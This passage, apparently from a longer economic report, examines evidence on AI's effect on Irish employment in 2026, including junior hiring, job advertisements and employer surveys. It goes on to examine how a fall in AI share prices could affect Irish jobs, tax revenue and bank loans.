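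The CSO also introduced a new classification of industries in the survey in the first quarter of 2026. Some companies may have been reclassified into or out of the technology sector, which would distort comparisons with earlier years unless the older figures use the same classification. The Department of Finance relied on such a comparison when it found that young people's employment in technology fell steeply over the three years to that quarter.

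The unemployment rate changed little, from 4.6 per cent in November 2025 to 4.7 per cent in November 2026, according to the CSO's *Monthly Unemployment November 2026* (2026). The November 2026 rate was 11.7 per cent among people aged 15 to 24 and 3.6 per cent among those aged 25 to 74. The figures for October and November are forecasts, which the CSO may revise. In February, Fortune (2026) had put youth unemployment at almost 12 per cent and reported that it had been rising since the third quarter of 2024, so the rise seems to have levelled off.

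These age groups are a poor test of whether AI is hurting graduates, because many graduates are 25 or older. Youth unemployment looks worse under a wider definition of youth. More than 80,000 people aged 34 and under were unemployed in the second quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Why do so many under-35s struggle to find work* (2026). That was more than half of all unemployed people.

Many young people told the newspaper that shops, hotels and restaurants had turned them down for being overqualified. Their experience complicates one explanation of the dispute in February and March, that computing graduates who can't find programming jobs take hotel jobs instead. If hotels won't hire them either, a shortage of junior technology jobs could lead to unemployment as well as to worse jobs. Interviews can't show how common this is, and employers may have had other reasons for rejecting the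 applicants.

### Behind the 16 per cent fall in junior hiring

The most detailed Irish evidence on junior hiring came in October from the Labour Market Pulse. IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies, publishes it with Microsoft and LinkedIn. The Irish Times put the report's most striking figure in a headline, *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026). *Ireland ranks fourth globally for AI engineering talent* (Kitson, 2026) gave the figures needed to interpret that drop.

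| Hiring on LinkedIn in Ireland, change in a year, per cent | All levels | Entry level |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations, September 2026 | −6.7 | −8.3 |
| AI-augmented occupations, second quarter of 2026 | −10.8 | −16.2 |

Hiring at all levels in the same occupations fell by 10.8 per cent, so most of the 16.2 per cent fall in entry-level hiring wasn't specific to beginners. The 10.8 per cent figure includes entry-level jobs, so hiring of experienced workers fell by less. If three in ten hires were at entry level, it fell by about 8.5 per cent, and the gap between the two groups was about half the size of the entry-level fall. Across all occupations in September, the two falls were almost the same.

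IDA Ireland and its partners found no clear evidence that the overall slowdown was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI, or that it was disproportionately affecting entry-level hiring. They did see signs of a sharper drop in junior hiring in software engineering and data analysis, and noted that CSO data pointed to weaker outcomes for younger workers in ICT services. They said it was unclear how far AI was responsible. IDA wants to attract technology companies and Microsoft sells AI, so neither has much reason to exaggerate the problem.

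The figures cover occupations, not the sectors in the headline, and "augmented" suggests that AI helps people in these occupations more than it replaces them. Beginners may do badly there because AI can help an experienced analyst by taking over the data cleaning that a trainee used to do. Complementarity is scored for a whole occupation, so the score can hide a gain for senior staff and a loss for the people who would have joined them.

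Hiring fell by 11.3 per cent in Britain and 18.1 per cent in Germany in the year to September, much more than in Ireland. Yet Ireland ranked first in Europe in Microsoft's measure of the share of working-age people who use generative AI. If AI were the main reason for weak hiring, Ireland might be expected to have the largest fall of the three. A comparison of three very different economies can't settle the question, but the slowdown clearly has other causes.

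Payroll records appear to contradict LinkedIn's data. The CSO's *Labour Market Churn Q3 2026* (2026) counted 328,120 hirings in the third quarter, 11 per cent more than a year earlier, and 147,313 newly created jobs, up 16.5 per cent. However, a reorganisation of employers and payrolls in health and social work affected both totals. When staff move to a new payroll, the records can show them leaving one employer and joining another even though their work and workplace have not changed.

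The CSO doesn't give the size of this effect in its main findings. Roughly, if the reorganisation accounted for the whole increase of 20,833 in job creation and added the same number of hirings, other hirings rose by about 4 per cent. If the effect was larger, other hirings may not have risen at all. LinkedIn's figures also come from its members, who are more likely to be office workers than cleaners or builders. Hiring could therefore have grown across the economy while it fell in the professions that people worry about most. The payroll release doesn't give people's reasons for changing jobs, and it breaks the figures down by sector and firm size, so it can't show whether beginners are losing out.

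The later figures are also harder to interpret because the ECB raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point in June in response to the energy shock. Higher energy prices, more expensive loans and AI could all have made employers more cautious in the second half of the year.

### AI jobs are growing quickly from a small base

Job advertisements show what employers want, and they change sooner than employment does. They don't show whether anyone filled an advertised post or whether the employer cut another one. The results also depend heavily on the definition of an AI job.

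In June, the accountancy firm PwC reported that Irish job advertisements requiring AI skills had increased by 60 per cent in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Irish job ads requiring AI-related skills jumped 60% last year, PwC says* (2026). Such advertisements made up 2.3 per cent of postings in 2024. On Indeed, more than 11 per cent of Irish postings mentioned AI terms in November 2025. LinkedIn, which counted only postings requiring AI engineering skills, found that their share had grown by 29 per cent in the six years to 2025.

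A small category can also grow rapidly while the total falls. Suppose employers place 100,000 advertisements in one year, of which 2,300 ask for AI skills. The next year, AI advertisements increase by 60 per cent, but the total falls by 7.6 per cent, as Irish postings on Indeed did in the year to February 2026. Employers then place 1,380 more advertisements that ask for AI skills and almost 9,000 fewer that do not.

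The same caution applies to the summer's most optimistic finding. In August, the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs published a report by Smyth, *The Irish Labour Market and AI in 2026*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland’s labour market emerges as a global front runner* said that Ireland was generating AI jobs at two to three times the pace of other EU countries and ranked second in the EU for AI skills, behind Luxembourg. These are good signs for people who already have the skills. But the comparison of AI job growth leaves out the jobs that AI replaces, so it can't show whether the country gains overall. If the figure comes from job advertisements, like the doubling of "AI jobs" that the government announced in 2025, it doesn't count people at work.

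PwC's analysis also suggests why the growth may not help beginners much. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which covers many countries, found that junior roles highly exposed to AI were seven times more likely than the least exposed ones to demand skills such as leadership and strategic thinking, which employers traditionally expect from senior staff. A job advertised as junior can therefore be out of reach for someone straight from college. However, the share of junior roles demanding these skills may still be small, and employers often hire people who don't meet every requirement.

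### Employers and workers give their own accounts

The hiring platform IrishJobs surveyed 502 employers and 987 workers for its 2026 hiring update, according to Jobs.ie's *Ireland’s Job Market 2026*. RTÉ's *Almost half of employers reduce entry and graduate level roles* reported that almost half of the employers had reduced the number of entry-level and graduate roles, amid rising labour costs and greater use of AI. It is hard to know what AI contributed, because a café that had no AI and cut a junior post because wages had gone up would also count towards the result.

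The result is a share of employers, so it doesn't show how the number of jobs changed. If nine small firms each cut one trainee post and a large firm adds 20, then 90 per cent of employers have cut junior roles, but the total number of those roles has risen by 11. Nearly half of the employers also planned to increase hiring in the second half of the year. The same firms could have given both answers if they were replacing trainees with specialists.

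The number of professional jobseekers rose by 51 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to ThinkBusiness' *Irish professionals seeking work surge 51%* (2026), although the CSO found fewer unemployed people in the same quarter. Both figures can be correct because people looking for a professional job may already have one. More people could be looking because they are worried about their present jobs, or because they are confident they can find better ones.

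Surveys are most useful for learning how people use AI, because workers know this better than statistical offices do. In an ECB survey of consumers in August, 44 per cent of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly and around 18 per cent used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. In June, 56 per cent of people using it at work told the ECB that they completed more work. Users who had noticed no increase most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the results.

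Kitson reports a Microsoft finding that 63 per cent of Irish workers now use AI tools at work. The government coincidentally gave the same percentage in 2024 for workers in exposed occupations, but the two figures measure different things. Some workers in exposed occupations don't use AI, while some in less exposed jobs do, such as roofers who use chatbots to write quotes.

Even if most users do get more done, they can't say in a survey whether their employer will take on more business or cut staff as a result.

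### Why firms that use AI can hire while total employment falls

In one of the more encouraging findings from Europe, the European Central Bank reported that firms making significant use of AI were more likely to hire. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally cut staff after adopting AI. It is much weaker evidence about overall employment, because a company can grow by taking customers from its competitors.

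Suppose two payroll bureaus each employ 50 clerks, and each clerk processes 1,000 payslips a month. The first bureau adopts AI, which lets each clerk process 1,500. It cuts its prices, wins most of its rival's customers and hires six more clerks.

| | Clerks before | Clerks after | Payslips before | Payslips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau that uses AI | 50 | 56 | 50,000 | 84,000 |
| Bureau that doesn't | 50 | 16 | 50,000 | 16,000 |
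| Both | 100 | 72 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Researchers comparing the two firms would find that the AI user had grown by 12 per cent while the other had shrunk. They might conclude that AI creates jobs, although 28 of the 100 clerks have lost theirs. To keep all 100 in work at the new level of productivity, the first bureau would have to employ 84 clerks, and customers would have to want 42 per cent more payslips. Few would, because a company needs only enough payslips for its staff. The outcome could be much better in software or legal advice, where lower prices might let people buy services they couldn't afford before.

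The direction of cause is also uncertain, since firms that are already growing may be the ones that buy AI. A firm that is "more likely to hire" isn't necessarily growing, because it may be replacing people who left.

French evidence supports this caution. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, a summary of the bank's research, reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from employment at other firms, based on the firms' own reports of their AI use. But since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could easily do or assist with the work. Contract terminations had fallen too, so staff numbers could remain steady while it became harder for newcomers to get hired.

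The Irish Expert Group warned in its August report that differences in AI use between large and small companies could produce a two-speed economy, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026). In the payroll example, the second bureau's clerks lose their jobs because of AI that their employer never bought. A survey that asked their employer whether AI had led it to cut staff could miss the connection.

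### Were older workers hit just as hard?

Until December, most of the evidence of harm in Ireland concerned young people. On 1 December, The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reported that mature and young workers had been harmed about equally, according to a conference on the future of work. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had incorporated AI most effectively.

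This is hard to reconcile with the Department of Finance's February finding that employment in technology had fallen among people under 30 and risen among those aged 30 to 59. But Eurofound studies the whole EU, and the Irish pattern may be unusual. The Department's comparison also leaves out people aged 60 and over, so it wouldn't show whether companies were encouraging their oldest staff to retire early.

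The two findings may also differ because one concerns hiring and the other employment. A technology company might have 200 employees under 30 and 800 older ones, and normally hire 50 people a year from each group to keep the numbers stable. If it cuts hiring in both groups by 40 per cent, it hires 20 fewer people from each group every year. After two years it has about 40 fewer young employees, a fall of 20 per cent, and 40 fewer older ones, a fall of 5 per cent. Someone looking only at employment could conclude that the cuts mainly affected the young, even though hiring fell equally in both groups.

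This can explain only part of the Irish result, because employment rose in the older group. The French research doesn't settle the question either, because it compares young people in exposed occupations with young people in other occupations, so it doesn't show that older applicants were unaffected.

Eurofound's statement therefore justifies looking more closely at older jobseekers, but not yet discarding the evidence about young people. If further research confirmed it, it would matter for policy, because a 55-year-old accounts clerk who loses a job has fewer years to recover the cost of retraining, and programmes for graduates wouldn't help.

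### From 110,000 vulnerable jobs to 800,000

In July, Engineers Ireland, the professional body for engineers, published a study that estimated that around 110,000 Irish jobs were at risk of automation, with clerical and high-tech workers the most vulnerable, according to The Irish Times' *Clerical and high-tech workers most at risk from AI growth, study finds* (2026). That estimate is much lower than the earlier Irish figures.

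| Source of estimate | Workers | Share, per cent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, June 2024 | over 800,000 | 30 | in occupations where AI could substitute for workers |
| Central Bank article, March 2026 | about 395,000 | at least 14 | in jobs with high exposure and low potential for augmentation |
| ESRI and Department of Finance, April 2026 | 148,000 | 7 | lose their jobs, by assumption |
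| Engineers Ireland, July 2026 | about 110,000 | 4 | in jobs that could be vulnerable to automation |

The estimates in the table depend on how likely or how complete automation has to be before a job counts as at risk, so they don't show that the risk shrank over two years. Rising employment in the autumn doesn't prove any of the estimates wrong. The studies differ less on who is at risk than on how many people are, and clerical workers are among those most at risk in all of them.

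High-tech workers are a more complicated case, given the forecast in The Irish Times that Ireland will need almost 50,000 more digital specialists by 2030. Both predictions could come true if AI takes over routine programming while companies need more people to design and secure their systems. The forecast for specialists will be too high if AI also becomes able to do more of the design and security work. Demand for skills in this field is hard to predict four years ahead.

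The Department of Finance's October warning about AI and employment concerns the medium term, so it is difficult to test quickly. Strong employment in late 2026 doesn't rule out later job losses, because companies may need several years to reorganise work around a new technology and may wait for a recession before cutting staff.

### What to watch next

Better data would help to reveal such a change early. In October, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) reported in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* on a Brussels workshop that chose four monitoring priorities: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure, and workers' share of GDP. They noted that total employment so far showed little immediate displacement, and proposed an EU body that would publish live dashboards rather than occasional reports.

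The last of those measures would work badly in Ireland, where a few multinationals can move GDP. Irish GDP fell by 17.1 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If total pay had started at 30 per cent of GDP and stayed the same in euros, its share would have risen to 36 per cent without any gain for workers. It would be better to use modified national income, which removes some of these distortions.

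The gap in data on AI adoption is bigger. Goodger and Wierzbicka point out that AI companies hold the reliable data on who uses their systems, and want researchers to have a right of access to it. Usage records linked to occupations could show whether Irish accountants mostly ask AI to check their work or to do it for them. Combined with payroll records, they could also show whether junior hiring falls after firms start to delegate whole tasks to AI, which neither job advertisements nor opinion surveys can establish.

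## November 2026: how a fall in AI shares could reach Irish jobs, taxes and loans

Irish employment was still growing and most borrowers were repaying their loans when the Central Bank published its Financial Stability Review on 19 November 2026. The risks that concerned the bank came mainly from abroad. Investors had valued AI companies highly, the companies were borrowing heavily, and Ireland is particularly exposed to a fall in their shares because it relies on large technology groups for tax revenue and jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026).

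The Review looks at the financial system as a whole. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2025:II* (2025) explains that the Bank uses the Review to examine bad outcomes that may happen, rather than to make forecasts.

### Why debt makes a fall more dangerous

Global growth held up in 2026 but increasingly depended on AI investment, much of it paid for with debt, according to The Dublin Channel's *Central Bank warns global risks to Irish financial system are rising*. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company raises money by selling shares and its plans fail, but a company that borrowed still owes the money, and the loss can spread to the funds, insurers and banks that lent it.

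The Bank of England estimated that the biggest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

The Central Bank was also concerned about circular financing. For example, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's processors. The chip maker then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The European Central Bank warned in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* that such deals make real demand hard to gauge. It thought share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and noted that optimism about AI had kept supporting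 markets despite recent volatility.

In May, the Central Bank of Ireland warned in *Global risks to Irish financial system have intensified* (2026) that weaknesses among non-bank lenders and funds could make a market fall worse. A fund that borrowed to buy shares may have to sell them when prices drop, which pushes prices down further.

### From share prices to jobs

The best Irish estimate of the damage came from the Department of Finance in July. Reuters' *Ireland highly exposed to AI-related U.S. equity price correction, finance ministry says* (2026) reported that in the Department's central scenario, American shares fall by around 10 per cent and recover gradually. Modified domestic demand would then be 1.6 per cent lower within a year than otherwise. Investment would drop by 4.5 per cent, exports by 2.6 per cent and consumer spending by 0.7 per cent.

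Employment growth would be 0.7 percentage points weaker over the first year. With 2.88 million people at work, that means about 20,000 fewer jobs than without the shock. In March the Central Bank forecast employment growth of 1.8 per cent for 2027, so a shock of this size would slow that to about 1.1 per cent.

If shares fell by 20 per cent, domestic demand would fall by around 3.25 per cent, almost exactly twice the fall in the central scenario. In a real crash, the damage may not grow in proportion, because forced selling and nervous lenders could make the second 10 per cent much more harmful than the first. The Irish Times article *How bad would an AI crash really be for Ireland?* (2026) called the exercise "limited but useful", which seems fair.

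A fall in a company's share price can reduce hiring because it makes raising money more expensive and puts managers under pressure to cut costs. An American company that is cutting costs everywhere may well cut them in Dublin, where service jobs are relatively easy to move.

In June, the Central Bank of Ireland raised its forecast for domestic growth in 2026 to 3.3 per cent, largely because of exceptionally strong business investment, particularly in AI and data centres. But the Department of Finance expected this investment to have a fairly limited direct effect on employment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*. Data centres also rely heavily on imported equipment, so if companies stopped building them, the fall in domestic demand would probably make the harm to Irish workers look greater than it was.

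Even so, in late 2025 ESRI's economists considered an AI bubble a larger risk to Ireland than to other economies outside the United States, according to the Irish Examiner's *ESRI* (2025).

### From jobs and profits to tax

The technology sector accounts for just over 6 per cent of Irish employment but 17 per cent of income tax and over 20 per cent of corporation tax, according to Reuters. The average technology worker therefore pays about three times as much income tax as the average worker in other sectors.

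If the technology sector cut a tenth of its staff, or about 17,000 people, and those people earned the sector's average pay, the state would lose around 1.7 per cent of its income tax revenue. It would lose about 0.5 per cent if the same number of job losses were spread across the rest of the economy. Income tax revenue could also fall before anyone lost a job, because technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, and the tax due on those shares depends on their price.

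The effect on corporation tax is harder to predict. Companies pay it on their profits, so a fall in the share price doesn't reduce it directly. If investors decide they overpaid for a company whose sales haven't fallen, its tax bill may hardly change, but if the shares fall because customers have stopped buying AI services, profits and tax will fall too. The Department called the possible damage to the public finances "significant", but its size would depend heavily on why shares fell.

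Excess corporation tax is the part that activity in Ireland doesn't explain, and the Central Bank's estimate of it gives an idea of how much revenue the state could lose. The table shows the Bank's March estimates for 2025 and forecasts for the next three years.

| € billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Excess corporation tax | 16.5 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
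| Balance without the excess | −7.6 | −11.3 | −13.6 | −17.9 |

A fall in AI shares wouldn't necessarily remove all of this, because drug companies also pay a lot of corporation tax. Before the autumn, the Department projected total receipts of €35.3 billion for 2026, which would put the technology sector's share at a little over €7 billion. If half of that disappeared in 2027, the surplus would shrink from €7.7 billion to about €4.2 billion. The budget would go into a large deficit only if the losses were much greater or other industries were in trouble at the same time. (Some companies that most people think of as technology firms may count as manufacturers in the tax statistics, so the true dependence could be higher.)

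Officials find these receipts hard to predict even without a crash. In mid-September the Department signalled that they would beat the €35.3 billion projection by "a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). About two weeks later the Department admitted that receipts would rise in 2026 but miss even recent forecasts, according to the newspaper's *Budget day looms amid first hints of uncertainty over corporation tax* (2026).

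The new 15 per cent minimum tax rate for companies with revenue above €750 million will help. Harris expects it to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). But the Central Bank's March forecasts already allowed for a boost from this tax, so the €5 billion can't simply be added to the surpluses in the table. The money also comes from large companies, many of them the multinationals the state already depends on. In May, Makhlouf called the government "slightly too reliant on a small number of corporates", according to RTÉ.

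The Central Bank has modelled a similar loss caused by American tariffs. The worst case in its 2025 article combined weaker corporation tax with a slowdown in multinational investment, leading to a budget deficit of €17.7 billion by the end of the decade, according to The Irish Times' *US tariffs could punch €18bn hole in public finances* (2025). This is a useful guide to how bad the damage could be if multinationals pulled back, but not to how likely a fall in AI shares is to make them do so.

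### From lost pay to unpaid loans

The links from here to the banks are based more on reasoning than measurement. There is no estimate of how many borrowers would stop repaying their loans after a given fall in AI shares, or what that would cost Irish banks.

Technology workers earn more than most, and the state replaces a smaller share of their pay if they lose their jobs. The median ICT professional in the ESRI study earns about €1,130 a week. Pay-Related Benefit would start at its maximum of €450, about 40 per cent of that, whereas a keyboard clerk would get the full 60 per cent. A couple who relied on a technology salary to get their mortgage could quickly have trouble paying it.

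Some of the 20,000 fewer jobs would be ones that companies never filled, so there would be fewer than 20,000 redundancies. Graduates who missed out on those jobs and had no mortgage wouldn't add to mortgage defaults.

Suppose that 5,000 mortgage holders lose their jobs, that each owes €200,000, and that 1,000 of them stop paying. Banks then have €200 million of troubled loans. If they recover 80 per cent of the money, they lose €40 million, which wouldn't threaten a large bank. The losses would be much larger in a long slump with falling house prices, because more people would stop paying and the banks would recover less from each home. Banks could also lose money on loans to landlords who rent offices to technology firms, or to businesses whose customers work at those firms.

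### What would soften the shock

Households have some protection from a fall in AI shares, despite Ireland's dependence on technology firms. In March, the Central Bank of Ireland put their saving rate at around 15 per cent of disposable income, which is high by historical standards. This average includes households with no savings. Most household wealth is in housing, so a fall in share prices would affect households less directly, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Disorderly correction' to AI-fuelled surge in US stocks could 'spill over'*. In November, Makhlouf said the performance of most loans was historically healthy, but acknowledged that some groups were more vulnerable.

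The Central Bank kept its capital buffers and mortgage rules unchanged in November. The buffers require banks to hold extra capital (money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses) so that they can keep lending in a downturn. The mortgage rules limit how much people can borrow relative to their income and the value of the home. These limits make it less likely that a household needs two full technology salaries to meet its repayments, though they can't prevent redundancies.

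The state had cash and other liquid assets of €39 billion at the end of 2025, including the receipts from the Apple case. That would more than cover the deficits of €11.3 billion and €13.6 billion that the Central Bank forecasts for 2026 and 2027 without excess corporation tax. But the state planned to spend a significant part of the cash on its 2026 funding needs. It has also been putting money into two savings funds. The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund can help keep public building projects going in a downturn, and the Future Ireland Fund is for long-term costs such as those of an ageing population.

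Ireland could borrow as well, since the Central Bank expected public debt to fall from 62 per cent of modified national income in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2028. But borrowing has become more expensive, and the Central Bank warned in its November Review that higher government bond yields leave governments less room to respond to shocks.

### If AI succeeds and replaces workers

The events described so far begin with AI disappointing investors. The opposite danger is that AI works well enough for employers to replace staff. In April, the ESRI and the Department of Finance simulated how much income tax would be lost if that happened.

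AI's failure and its success would put different people at risk. If AI disappoints, software engineers, sales staff at technology companies and data centre builders are at risk, while payroll clerks elsewhere are safer because the software that might have replaced them is worse than expected. If AI succeeds, the clerks are at risk, but the companies selling the software do well, so higher corporation tax receipts might make up for some of the lost income tax. A course in AI skills is also more likely to help if AI succeeds. If the industry shrinks, a clerk who has just retrained as an AI specialist would be competing with experienced people who had lost their jobs.

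The Central Bank has mostly analysed AI as an investment that could go wrong, through high share prices, debt and circular deals. According to The Journal, the Bank's May Review also warned that risks might materialise if AI either exceeded or disappointed expectations, and that faster success would disrupt other sectors more, particularly software. AI's success could therefore also reduce technology jobs in Ireland, if customers use AI in place of products from software companies that employ people in Dublin.

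The Central Bank gave much less attention to the risk of AI replacing workers. In February, its supervisors didn't name this among the risks to lenders. In November, Makhlouf listed "any potential disruptive labour market implications from AI" among the things that could challenge the resilience of households and businesses, according to Meath Chronicle's *Central Bank warns global risks could threaten Ireland’s financial resilience* (2026). He linked AI job losses to financial stability as a possibility, without estimating the size of the risk. The ECB's November Review included a special feature on what the use of AI in finance and the wider economy could mean for financial stability.

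Both dangers could also arrive together, because AI can be useful to employers even if investors earn less from it than they expected. Internet use kept growing after the shares of internet companies crashed in 2000. If competition made AI very cheap, employers could replace clerks cheaply while the companies that had borrowed to build data centres struggled to repay their debts. Ireland would then lose income tax from the clerks and corporation tax from the technology companies, and would have to cover both losses from savings that might have paid for retraining.
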